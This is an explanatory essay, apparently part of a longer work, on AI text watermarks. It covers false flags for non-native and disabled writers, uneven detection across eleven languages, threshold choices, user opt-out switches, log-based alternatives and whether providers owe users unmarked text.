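Light proofreading rarely leaves enough of a watermark to detect. But someone writing in a second language usually gives the model more to correct, so the text ends up with more of the model's words. So two students who follow the same rule on AI use and give an assistant the same instruction can hand in essays with very different watermark scores.

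How much watermark a corrected text carries depends on the kind of mistakes as well as their number. "Recieve" has only one realistic correction, so "receive" carries practically no watermark. "She suggested me to take the train" could become "She suggested that I take the train", "She advised me to take the train" or "She told me to take the train". The watermark key can influence which of these the model writes, so the correction can carry part of the watermark. Second-language writing has many sentences of this kind.

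Suppose two students each hand in a 400-token essay corrected by a model with the imaginary 65% watermark. The model freely chose 20 tokens in the first essay and 100 in the second. On average, the first has 3 more green tokens than unmarked text and the second has 15 more, while chance alone typically shifts the count by 10. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag the first essay about 2% of the time and the second about 20% of the time. If the essays were four times as long with the same proportions, it would flag them about 4% and 75% of the time.

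### What happened to real essays

In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 8,884 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, and 385 essays by British and American students. All were 250 to 400 words long. Two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, edited the essays, using either Aaronson's rule or a green list to watermark the output. Su Weijie, who co-wrote the paper, is also the corresponding author of OpenAI's report on textGrain.

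The team wrote seven instructions for the models. The mildest was to correct only spelling and grammar, without changing wording or style. The next five allowed other kinds of editing, such as fixing awkward sentences or improving transitions. The last was to expand the student's text into a complete essay, which the team treated as a clear breach of the rules.

In a sample of 200 TOEFL essays on one topic, 4% of the unaided originals had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce. After Phi-4-mini had corrected only the spelling and grammar, 25.5% did. So a teacher who allowed grammar help and flagged every essay below 0.05 would suspect about a quarter of the students who had followed the rule. (This is a lenient threshold. OpenAI's published tests aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, which would flag fewer of them.)

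The models also changed the non-native essays more than the native ones, judging by how many words and word pairs the original and corrected versions shared. To measure the effect on accusations, the team set a threshold that they expected about 5% of rule-abiding essays to exceed. They based it on the edited versions of all 385 native essays and only five non-native ones, as a school with few international students might. The table shows how many rule-abiding non-native essays exceeded it.

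| Help that the rules allow | Phi-4-mini, Aaronson's rule | Phi-4-mini, green list | Qwen2.5-7B, Aaronson's rule | Qwen2.5-7B, green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar only | 12.7% | 8.8% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Also awkward sentences | 13.2% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Rephrasing for clarity | 9.4% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Logical flow | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Readability | 4.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
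| Transitions | 8.6% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Native writers should exceed the threshold about 5% of the time, because they wrote nearly all the essays used to set it. When the rules allow only grammar help, non-native writers therefore face roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times that risk. The gap shrinks with heavier editing and sometimes reverses, so the strictest rule about AI can be the one that treats non-native students worst. A likely reason the gap shrinks is that a model asked to make an essay more readable rewrites much of the text, however good the writer's English is.

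The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The two collections differ in topic and type of essay as well as in the writers' first language. Each model also edited a finished essay only once, whereas students often revise with an assistant over several exchanges. Larger assistants may also be better at leaving correct sentences unchanged.

*Silent Discrimination*, by Xie, describes an analysis of 1,500 TOEFL essays with three levels of AI help and calls the resulting bias a "digital accent". *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a demonstration of the bias. However, the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania lists *Silent Discrimination* as a funded research proposal, and its abstract gives no figures. The measurements in *Who Gets Flagged?* are much better evidence.

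### Why this is not an ordinary false alarm

The corrected essays contain a model's words, so a detector that reports the mark in one of them is correct. The mistake occurs when a teacher then treats permitted help as misconduct. Xie and colleagues also call these cases false positives, but they mean students wrongly suspected of breaking a rule, not unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked.

Style-based detectors have mistaken human writing for machine writing, especially when the writer is not a native English speaker. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors called 61% of the TOEFL essays machine-written, but only about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays,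 and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

Liang and colleagues traced this to predictability. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose words that a language model would predict, and many detectors treated predictable words as a sign of AI. To test this, they had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

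A watermark would reverse the first result. If a student used a watermarked assistant to enrich the vocabulary of a TOEFL essay and avoid those detectors, the essay would look more human to them but would also pick up the watermark, so a watermark test could flag it.

For writers who use no AI, a watermark is much fairer than a detector that relies on predictability, because their text can match the key only by chance, however good their English is. Xie's sample is consistent with this, with 4% of unaided TOEFL essays flagged. A limited vocabulary could still cause a few extra false alarms if the detector counts repeated phrases more than once. Liang and colleagues recommended watermarking as more promising than predictability-based detectors.

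The 61% figure shouldn't be generalized to all style-based detectors today. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech with three types of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong and language models assign the errors low probability.

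Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on non-native researchers' manuscripts from before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from almost zero to 100%. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's rate fell from 17% to 8% and another's rose from 20% to 27%. An editing company supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the paper's authors, and the study had no native writers for comparison. But the rates varied so much that a claim about "AI detectors" means little unless it names the detector.

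### Stigma, and writers with disabilities

OpenAI's worry about non-English speakers was partly about stigma. The company updated its post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) in August of that year. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI* quotes the update as saying that OpenAI's research suggested a watermark could disproportionately affect some groups. For example, people might look down on non-native speakers for using AI to help them write.

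Stigma can harm writers even when the detector and the teacher make no mistakes. If people regard marked text as second-rate or slightly dishonest, those who rely most on AI to write fluent English lose the most, even where the rules allow its use. OpenAI has since launched its mark in the EU, where most people who write in English learned it as a second language. The company's legal duty to mark text may well explain the change, but the law doesn't remove the risk OpenAI described.

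The same reasoning applies to some people with disabilities. Someone who finds it hard to organise sentences after a brain injury may need a model to rephrase most of a letter, and the letter will carry a strong mark. A dyslexic writer who needs only the spelling fixed should have less trouble, because most spelling corrections leave the model no choice of words. These are inferences from how the mark works, not results from tests with disabled writers.

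The closest measurement is in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's 2019 style-based detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. The result also doesn't apply to watermark detection, which an unusual style wouldn't affect.

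### The same mark in eleven languages

A watermark can also work better in some languages than in others. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six methods, including SynthID-Text and a green list, on three open models in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. For each combination of method, model and language, they generated 500 pairs of marked and unmarked texts from the same prompts, with each text at most 200 tokens long.

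They tested two versions of each model. The base version has only learned to continue text, and they gave it sentences with the same meaning in all eleven languages. The instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests, as chat assistants are, and they gave it prompts written by native speakers. The table shows the share of texts watermarked with SynthID-Text that the detector identified, at a false positive rate of 1%.

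| Model | Base version, average | Tuned version, average | Tuned version, worst language | Tuned version, languages below four fifths of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 99% | 94% | 79% | 1 of 11 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | about 100% | 91% | 78% | 1 of 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 100% | 60% | 42% | 10 of 11 |

With the base models, SynthID-Text scored at least 99% in every language, so it would have passed almost any test of equal treatment. With the tuned versions, which are closer to what people use, the result depends heavily on the model. The other five methods did worse. The ordinary green list, for example, averaged between 39% and 69% on the tuned models.

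The last column uses the four-fifths test, which comes from American guidelines on hiring. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Nemecek and colleagues apply it to detection rates, comparing each language with the one that has the highest rate, which may not be English. Ten languages failed on Gemma. For that to happen with an average detection rate of 60%, the detector must have found more than 75% of the texts in the best language.

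A low detection rate harms some people who use a language and helps others. Readers get less protection against undisclosed AI text and teachers miss more of it, but a student who hands in a model's essay is less likely to get caught. The audit's word "underserved" reflects the interests of people who want to detect AI text. For someone who fears a wrongful accusation, the false positive rate in their language matters more than the detection rate.

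Nemecek and colleagues also found that detection gaps followed language families more closely than chance would explain. They caution that six of the eight families had only one language in the test. Turkish, for instance, was the only Turkic language.

The cause of the large drop on Gemma is unclear. The tuned and base versions received different prompts, so the further training may not explain all of it. The audit suggests that the tuned models had more choice of words, but more choice normally makes a watermark easier to detect. It seems more likely that tuning left the models with fewer likely choices for each word, which would better fit the audit's finding that SynthID-Text changed the tuned Gemma's output very little.

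Differences in how models split text into tokens may also contribute. A common English word is often one token, while an equivalent Hindi word may need several, because tokenizers are trained mainly on English text. Suppose a passage has 100 free choices and the imaginary 65% watermark. If each choice is one token, the average z is 3. If each choice instead takes two tokens, and the first determines the second, the passage has 200 tokens, half of which carry no mark, and the average z drops to about 2.1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate falls from 75% to 42% for the same content.

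In a language that needs more tokens per word, a text reaches the 200-token limit in the European Code of Practice with fewer words, and possibly with less evidence of a watermark.

The audit shows that a good average result, or a good result in English, doesn't guarantee a good result in another language. It doesn't show how well the marks in Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT work in any language. The models it tested had 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than a leading assistant is likely to have. A small trial with a 72-billion-parameter model didn't raise detection in the worst language, but it used only a base model.

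### Does quality suffer more in some languages?

The same audit compared how much watermarked text differed from unmarked text. SynthID-Text and one other supposedly distortion-free method changed the text most, and the size of the change varied by language. The largest change was most often in Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese or Japanese, and never in English.

This finding and the earlier result that a non-distortionary mark leaves average quality unchanged can both hold, because the earlier result concerns averages over many keys and the audit measured finite sets of texts. The audit's three measures also count differences from unmarked text, whether or not the marked text is worse. One of them, for example, lowers the score equally whether the marked text is easier or harder for another model to predict. Meta's blind comparison is better evidence on whether readers notice. It covered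 four of the audit's non-English languages and found no preference for unmarked answers in any of them, though it tested TextSeal rather than SynthID-Text.

So the audit is a good reason to repeat human tests in more languages, especially with SynthID-Text, but it doesn't show that Hindi or Arabic speakers get worse answers.

### One threshold or eleven?

A provider can use one threshold for all languages or a separate one for each. A shared threshold is simpler, but it fixes only the overall false positive rate. Suppose eleven languages supply equal numbers of unmarked texts, and the share that exceeds the threshold is 5% in one language and 0.6% in each of the others. The overall rate is 1%, but writers in the first language are about eight times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged. Readers can't see this difference if the provider publishes only the overall rate.

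A shared threshold can also make detection fail. With Unigram, a green-list variant, on the base version of Gemma, a shared threshold detected none of the marked texts in any language. The pattern was clearly there, since a randomly chosen marked text outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one about 99% of the time. Separate thresholds raised the average detection rate to 80%.

The trouble came largely from texts in which the model had drifted into the wrong language. Some of these unmarked texts scored so high that they raised the shared threshold from about 4.5 to 14. When the team left them out, 99% of the marked texts scored above the shared threshold. A provider should therefore check its sample of unmarked text before blaming the watermark or the language.

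Separate thresholds can correct a badly chosen cutoff, but they did not improve SynthID-Text's average detection rate on the tuned Gemma. The rate was 60% with or without them because the marked texts themselves had weaker scores, which a new threshold can't change.

### Equal false alarms or equal detection?

When the watermark is weaker in one language than in another, no choice of thresholds can give both languages the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed watermarks. Suppose unmarked texts in languages A and B have the same spread of scores, centred on zero, but marked texts average z = 4 in A and z = 3 in B.

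| Thresholds | A: wrongly flagged | A: marked texts found | B: wrongly flagged | B: marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1% | 95% | 1% | 75% |
| 2.33 for A, 1.33 for B | 1% | 95% | 9% | 95% |
| 3.33 for A, 2.33 for B | 0.04% | 75% | 1% | 75% |

In the first row, people who write without AI face the same risk of being wrongly flagged in A and B, but readers of B get less protection. The second gives both sets of readers the same protection but wrongly flags nine times as many unmarked texts in B. The third equalises detection by catching fewer marked texts in A, and writers in B still face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than writers in A. Only a stronger mark or longer texts in B would close the gap without making anyone worse off.

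In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek and colleagues leave the choice between such standards to each use and legal system. There is a good argument for the standard in the first row whenever a result can lead to an accusation, because a false alarm then harms someone who did nothing wrong. A researcher estimating how much AI text is circulating in two languages accuses nobody, so they might prefer equal detection rates, or correct the totals for the difference.

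### Should non-native writers have their own threshold?

A program can recognise that a text is in Hindi and choose the right threshold for it, but it can't reliably tell from an English essay whether the writer grew up with English. Somebody has to supply that information.

Xie and colleagues designed their method for a teacher who has it. The teacher collects past essays that followed the rules, has a model give them the permitted help, and sends them to the detector. A new essay's position among these reference essays is then

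(1 + number of reference essays with at least as strong a mark) / (number of reference essays + 1)

and the teacher flags the new essay only if the result is 0.05 or less. If the new essay resembles the reference essays, the chance of wrongly flagging a student who followed the rules is at most 5%.

The formula needs at least 19 reference essays, because with fewer the result cannot be as low as 0.05. A small class may not have 19 suitable essays by non-native writers, so the team also tried using essays by native writers, giving more weight to those whose scores resembled the scores of non-native writers' essays. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini with Aaronson's rule when the class allows only spelling and grammar help. All the essays tested were by non-native writers.

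| Reference essays | Rule-abiding essays wrongly flagged | Found when the model also fixed awkward sentences | Found when the model expanded the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 native and 30 non-native, counted equally | 11.8% | 68% | 100% |
| The same essays, weighted | about 7% | 54–55% | 100% |
| The 30 non-native essays only | 3.4% | 41% | 99.9% |

The last two columns count only essays that the model had changed substantially. The fairer thresholds catch fewer of the students who went slightly beyond the rule, so the conflict from the previous example also appears in real data. But these thresholds still catch almost everyone who had the model expand the essay, which most teachers would care about far more.

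A separate threshold raises several problems. *Who Gets Flagged?* warns about the privacy cost of sorting people by background. The categories are also crude. A student who moved to an English-speaking country at six may write like a native speaker, while a native speaker with weak grammar gets no allowance. Students would have a reason to claim the status that gets a more lenient test, and some would resent having to declare it.

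Judging by the table, a simpler solution is to give everyone the threshold that suits the writers who need the most correction. Then nobody has to declare a first language, and native speakers with weak grammar get the same protection. The school would be less able to catch small breaches, but it could hardly prove those from a watermark anyway.

A much stricter threshold for everyone works in a similar way, at least for long essays. In the earlier 1,600-token example, the student whose essay needed many corrections had a 75% chance of being flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of one in a million, that chance falls to about 4%, and a detector would still find practically every unedited essay of that length written entirely by the model. The stricter threshold reduces detection much more for short texts.

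Schools can't make these adjustments on their own if the detector gives only a yes or no, as OpenAI's does, because Xie's method needs a score for each essay. It also needs reference essays edited by the model students use, since the strength of the mark varied between models. The school would have to send a batch of old student work to the provider. It would be more practical for providers to calibrate once, using essays students had agreed to share, and publish a recommended threshold for text that has been only lightly corrected.

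### Publishing error rates by language

Most standard tests of watermarks can't reveal these gaps. *Who Gets Flagged?* finds that three major test suites for text watermarks all use only English, and that none compares groups of writers. It adds that neither the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling rules require such comparisons.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that evaluators report false positives and missed watermarks separately for each language and group, at a fixed threshold. Evaluators would also give the number of texts and the margin of error, and repeat the test after common changes such as translation. Separate rates matter because the two kinds of error harm different people. A single accuracy figure could be equally high for two languages even if the errors were mostly missed watermarks in one and mostly false positives in the other.

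This is feasible for languages. A tester needs about 1,500 unmarked texts to measure a false positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. Covering the EU's 24 official languages would take about 36,000 texts, fewer than the audit generated. Measuring a rate of one in a million would take far more text, so the tester would have to rely partly on the mathematics of the detector.

Comparing groups of writers is harder, because it requires essays from people who have agreed to state their first language or disability. Only study participants need to disclose this, so a student who is later accused doesn't have to.

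Researchers could begin some of this work without the companies publishing anything. OpenAI's API customers can switch the mark on for some models, so a researcher with approved access to the detector could generate texts in many languages and count how many the detector flags. Claude's text already carries a mark everywhere, and Anthropic also gives researchers access to its detector. To measure false positive rates, researchers could run the detectors on texts that people wrote before chat assistants existed, such as the TOEFL essays for non-native English.

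## Could users be allowed to switch the mark off?

An off switch would be the simplest remedy for a student whose English needs a lot of correction. With the mark off, a detector would flag her corrected essay no more often than one she had written alone. But a student who had the model write the whole essay could use the same switch, and would have more reason to. Without a switch, every user gets marked text, including those with nothing to hide.

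Providers can't offer a general off switch for most text in the EU, because the law requires them to mark it and users can't waive that duty. But the law has exceptions and doesn't cover text that never reaches the EU, so providers can still choose whether to offer a switch in those cases.

### What would a clean result still tell you?

Suppose a model wrote half of 1,000 texts, and the detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If all the machine-written texts carry the mark, the detector flags 400 of them and 5 of the human-written ones. Of the 595 texts left, 100 are machine-written. So if the detector doesn't flag a text, the chance that a model wrote it drops from 50% to about 17%.

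Now suppose half of the machine-written texts come from people who switched the mark off. The detector finds 200 of the 250 marked texts and flags two or three of the other 250 by chance. About 38% of the unflagged texts are now machine-written, so a clean result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Machine-written texts with the mark switched off | Unflagged texts that are machine-written | Flagged texts that are machine-written |
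|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 99% |
| 10% | 22% | 99% |
| 30% | 31% | 98% |
| 50% | 38% | 98% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

A flag from the detector keeps nearly all its value as evidence of AI writing until almost everyone has switched the mark off. So a switch mainly hurts people who want to use the absence of a flag as evidence of human writing, and it is weak evidence of that anyway.

Nobody knows how many people would switch the mark off. The closest evidence is OpenAI's 2023 survey, in which nearly 30% of respondents said a mark could make them use ChatGPT less. Fewer might change the setting, since people tend to keep defaults.

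### Some people already have a choice

Many people can already get unmarked text, mostly for reasons unrelated to how they intend to use it, such as their location. Under OpenAI's plan, an eligible ChatGPT user in Lyon gets marked text but one in Geneva does not, even if both are applying for the same job.

Claude's users get the mark in both cities. United Nations University calls this a choice by Anthropic, since the Act doesn't require a mark on an answer for someone in Singapore or São Paulo. But Anthropic has difficulty predicting where a text will end up, and so does OpenAI, which applies its mark by region. A press release that ChatGPT writes in Geneva can reach a French newsroom the same afternoon, and according to PPC Land (2026), the rules also cover non-EU companies if people use their system's output in the EU.

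Whether users can avoid the mark also depends on how they access the model. OpenAI marks its chat answers in the EU but leaves the mark off for API customers unless they ask for it, so anyone who can write a short script can get unmarked text. With six older Claude models, developers may lose the mark if they change the sampling settings. *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for IT professionals, reports that from Opus 4.7 on, Claude's API returns an error if a request uses custom settings. Cornelißen thinks Anthropic solved the problem by removing the settings, but Opus 4.7 is older than the watermark, so the company may have had other reasons for removing them.

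Anyone with a good enough computer can also run an open model without a mark. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, told the drafters of the Code of Practice that the code's requirements for open models needed strengthening. Stricter rules could require developers to build a mark into the model itself, but someone who controls the model can retrain it or rewrite its output with another model.

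Most people can avoid the mark only by rewriting the text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, sees this as an advantage, because the mark shows up in proportion to how many of the AI's detailed choices the user kept. This works well for a confident writer, but someone who asked for help because they couldn't find the right phrases would have to replace the phrases they needed.

Users who know about rewriting tools can use them to remove the mark. Daring Fireball recommends Declaude, a web app that rewrites obviously AI-styled text in plain prose, and points out that it would also remove Claude's mark. If such a tool runs on a marked model, its output will carry that model's mark instead. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, replies that people have always made tools to strip out watermarks and that another one doesn't defeat Article 50. It advises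 anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of a text.

### Does suspicion gather on the wrong people?

James Padolsey, the programmer who made Declaude, thinks this uneven choice defeats the purpose of the mark. In a post called *Anthropic's Weak Watermarks Appease a Weak Law*, which Daring Fireball quotes at length, he argues that nobody treats a sum differently because a calculator worked it out, and nobody minds a spellchecker. He sees no principled reason to treat help as suspect only when the tool can write a whole sentence.

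He then argues that Anthropic put the mark on everything, although the law tries to separate harmless editing from generation. The mark can therefore implicate people who used the model only as an aid, but a motivated person can remove it by rewording the text. He concludes that the mark risks "concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users while remaining weakest against deliberate deception".

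The calculator comparison is the weaker part. Some exams ban calculators, and a pupil who secretly uses one has cheated even though the answer looks the same. Whether help is acceptable depends on the task, for sums as well as for essays. Padolsey also makes a tool that removes the mark, so he has a stake in the question.

His conclusion about suspicion is more convincing, and the earlier example can show to what extent it is true. Suppose 400 of the 500 machine-written texts come from ordinary users and 100 from people who want to deceive. In the last row, all the deceivers and 150 ordinary users turn the mark off.

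| Situation | Ordinary users flagged (of 400) | Deceivers flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No switch, nobody removes the mark | 320 | 80 |
| No switch, 30 deceivers remove or avoid the mark | 320 | 56 |
| No switch, all deceivers remove or avoid it | 320 | 1 |
| Switch available | 202 | 1 |

In the third row, where every deceiver already removes the mark, a switch spares about 118 ordinary users and lets no additional deceivers through. In the first row, it lets 79 more through. The case for a switch therefore depends largely on how many deceivers are too careless to remove the mark.

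Goedecke believes the mark will catch few people who wouldn't have been caught anyway, because people who paste obvious chatbot prose already give themselves away, and a suspicious reader can already check the rest with a style-based detector such as Pangram. He underrates how much better a watermark is than style as evidence, since a watermark's false positive rate can be calculated. But he is probably right that someone who works to fool Pangram will also work to remove a watermark.

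The usual reply to Padolsey is that most people never rewrite the model's text. The ICML case described earlier supports this, since hundreds of reviewers, all researchers in or near machine learning, left the model's telltale wording in. That trap was secret, though, while anyone can read about the marks in Claude and ChatGPT. A switch in the settings menu would also tempt people who would never look for a rewriting tool.

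### A partial signal still works in bulk

A mark that misses many individual texts can still measure how much machine-written text there is in a large collection. If the detector finds a share d of marked texts and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of marked texts = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 product reviews with the same detector, and it flags 20.75% of them. The estimated share of marked reviews is then (0.2075 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 25%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If half the machine-written reviews came from people who had switched the mark off, the true share of machine-written reviews would be 50%. The provider could publish how much of its output is unmarked so that researchers could correct for this, but the correction works only if marked and unmarked answers are equally likely to end up as reviews.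 Even without that correction, researchers could learn from changes in the marked share from one year to the next, as long as people opted out at about the same rate.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) rely on such uses, stating that the marks can help very large online platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, and label AI content. A platform can pool an account's posts, so each one can be short. With the imaginary 65% watermark, one 50-token post has an average z of 2.1, while 20 such posts together have an average z of 9.5. The platform would first need access to a detector, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists platforms among those who can apply for this purpose. A well-organised campaign can also avoid the mark by using an open model.

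A watermark that misses some AI text can still help estimate how much of a large collection was written by AI. That isn't a reason to stop users from switching the mark off, because such estimates can still work when many people opt out. They also don't require anyone to accuse an individual writer.

### Designs between always on and always optional

Providers could give users some of what they want from a switch without making the mark optional for all text. The last column is about text in the EU.

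| Design | What the user gains | What detection loses | Would the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only long texts | Unmarked short answers | Short posts, and essays assembled from short answers | Yes, below 200 tokens under the Code |
| Exempt proofreading | Less risk from permitted corrections | Little, if software can recognise proofreading | Yes |
| Let business customers choose | Control over their own products | Everything from customers who leave it off | Only if they mark the text another way or it is exempt |
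| Mark on export, not on screen | Unmarked private reading | Whatever people copy from the screen | Probably not for an ordinary chat assistant |
| Tell the user that a text is marked | A warning before they use it | Some texts that people then rewrite | Yes, in addition to the mark |
| Keep logs instead of marking | Ordinary word choices | Translations and heavily reworked text | Perhaps under the Act, but not under the Code |

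Marking only long texts makes little difference to detecting any single answer, since short marked texts often escape detection anyway. But someone could request ten 150-token paragraphs and assemble an unmarked 1,500-token essay, and a platform could no longer pool an account's short posts to check for a mark. The legal basis for exempting short texts is also uncertain. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the Act doesn't expressly exclude very short text and that only the Code sets the 200-token line. The guidelines exempt only things like single words and captions. PPC Land adds that the Code's drafters expect the line to move down as methods improve.

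Exempting proofreading would help the writers in the previous section most. For the 1,600-token essay with many corrections, the chance of a flag would drop from 75% to about 1%. The exception for standard editing allows this, but the job has to be identified as proofreading before the sampler picks the first word. A separate proofreading mode could compare the result with the original and, if more than a tenth of the words had changed, discard it and start again with the mark on. A cheat couldn't use this mode to remove the mark from an essay, because the sentences that the model copied would still fit the key.

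An unmarked translation mode would let users remove the mark with the assistant itself. A student in Berlin could have it write an essay in English, with a mark, and then ask it to translate the essay into German without one. Anthropic prevents this by marking translations, but that also puts a mark on translations of text that people wrote themselves. The European Commission names AI translations among its examples of exempt editing, although Orrick lists them among the texts that need a mark.

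Two smaller exemptions look easier to defend. The guidelines treat tools that help people with disabilities communicate as exempt when they only transform what the person wanted to say. They also treat source code as outside Article 50(2), including comments that are an integral part of it. A provider that stopped marking code would lose little, because detectors work poorly on code. Stopping would also remove one possible cause of the coding errors in Meta's tests.

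Leaving the choice to business customers, as OpenAI does, suits firms whose text falls outside the duty. Under the guidelines, one such group is companies whose output is strictly technical, such as factory maintenance instructions. Only a fixed number of people within the organisations concerned may see the output, and the company must have safeguards against leaks. A law firm's letters to its clients wouldn't qualify. Under OpenAI's design, a company's employees and customers get whatever setting the company picks.

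Marking text only when the user exports it would address the complaint about private conversations. But because software can't add the mark to finished text, the assistant would have to write a second, marked version when the user pressed "copy". The user would then export a different text from the one they had checked, possibly with a different date or figure. Users could also avoid the mark by retyping the first version or taking a screenshot. The guidelines allow lighter treatment of closed systems such as a car's navigation, but only if technical measures stop the output from leaving the product. They may also exempt live content that nobody records or stores, where marking isn't feasible. A chat assistant that saves its conversations meets neither condition.

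A provider could add a notice under each answer at almost no cost. The notice could say that the text carries a mark and that a check may later show the model's involvement. It would reach people who never open a help page. The guidelines permit visible labels as a complement, and Orrick reports that the Code encourages providers to offer visible marking to those who publish AI content. The notice shouldn't include a live detection score, because a user could then keep editing until the score fell.

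### What logs would cost in privacy

A provider that keeps an archive of its answers, as described earlier, does not need to alter their wording. It could store hashes (short codes computed from the text) of every ten consecutive words instead of the full text.

Checking text against logs would work better after light editing than today's watermarks do. If someone changes a quarter of the words in a 300-word answer at random, each run of ten words has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of staying intact. About 16 of the 291 runs would still match, and a single match can be strong evidence if the phrase is unusual. OpenAI's detector found the watermark in only 17% of 400-token texts after the same amount of editing.

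Proofreading would be a bigger problem with a log than with a watermark. When the assistant returns a corrected letter, the log contains the whole letter, so the writer's own sentences would match. The provider would have to exclude whatever the user had typed, which means storing or at least processing that text too.

A log would reduce users' privacy because the provider would hold a searchable trace of their conversations for years, including those about illness or divorce. Hashes hide the wording from a casual reader, but anyone with access to the log could guess a sentence and test whether the assistant had written it. PPC Land explains that the Code requires a provider to delete any text submitted for checking as soon as the check is over, whereas a log would keep a trace of every answer.

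The guidelines let a provider rely on a single technique, such as logging, if it meets the Act's requirements. But they also say that providers shouldn't process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data once detection no longer needs it. If detection relies on a log, it might always need that data. An earlier draft of the European Commission's Code let providers rely on logs or fingerprints where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, and gave text as the example. In the final Code, logging is an optional extra that requires a registry database, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. A company that has signed the Code therefore can't give its users unmarked text and rely on logs instead.

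## Do providers owe users unmodified text?

Some users want more than the option to turn watermarks off. They think a provider wrongs them by watermarking text it writes for them, even if the text is as good as it would be without the watermark. Judging that claim requires knowing what the provider would have supplied without the watermark.

### What would unmodified text be?

A company shapes a chat assistant's answer before the sampler picks a word. A newly trained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Further training on people's ratings turns it into an assistant. The company then adds hidden instructions to each conversation, makes the assistant refuse some requests, and chooses sampling settings such as the temperature.

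Hardly anyone who asks for unmodified text wants all this undone. John Gruber, the mark's best-known critic, accused Anthropic of adulterating Claude's text. Daniel Jalkut replied on Bitsplitting that only something pure can be adulterated.

That answers the charge that marked text is "adulterated", but users can demand unmodified text without believing in a pure original. They can mean that the sampler should use random numbers that nobody can reproduce later. Marked text always contains some information about the key, even if the watermark doesn't change the average probabilities, while text sampled with such numbers contains none. After "The weather today was cold and…", one layer of SynthID-Text's tournament lowers the entropy of the next word from 1.49 bits to about 1.37 on average, so the word carries about 0.12 bits of information about the key.

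So "unmodified" can have a definite meaning, though a narrower one than Gruber wants. It refers to where the randomness comes from, and unmodified text in this sense may not have the best word at every point.

### Does the mark differ from everything else in the answer?

In Daring Fireball, Gruber accepts limits on time and cost because he benefits from fast, cheap answers. But he calls it "patently offensive" for anything other than his own needs to affect the text.

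Like the watermark, other parts of a chat assistant serve someone other than the user. An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is protecting strangers, and a shop's chatbot has instructions that serve the shop.

A watermark is unusual because it keeps working after the user has taken the text away, and because only other people can read it, whereas a user can at least see a refusal. It is also present in harmless text, such as a birthday poem. In these respects it is more like a serial number than a safety rule. Manufacturers put serial numbers on cameras without wronging the buyers, so this difference doesn't show that watermarks wrong users. But it does mean that the provider has to justify the watermark by its benefit to other people.

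### Arguments for a duty

**Loyalty.** Most clients would feel betrayed if a human translator had agreed with an outsider to choose between equally good phrases in a pattern the outsider could recognise, even if the translations were flawless. Similarly, under English law, an agent can breach the duty of loyalty through an undisclosed conflict of interest even if the client loses nothing. This argument is better than Gruber's claim that watermarks lead to worse words, because no test of quality can refute it.

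But agents can usually resolve a conflict of interest by disclosing it and getting the client's consent, and professionals also have duties to outsiders. A lawyer, for example, may not mislead a court to help a client. The providers also haven't promised undivided loyalty. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care", which concerns competence. The loyalty argument is therefore strongest against a secret mark, or a mark in a private answer that no outsider will read.

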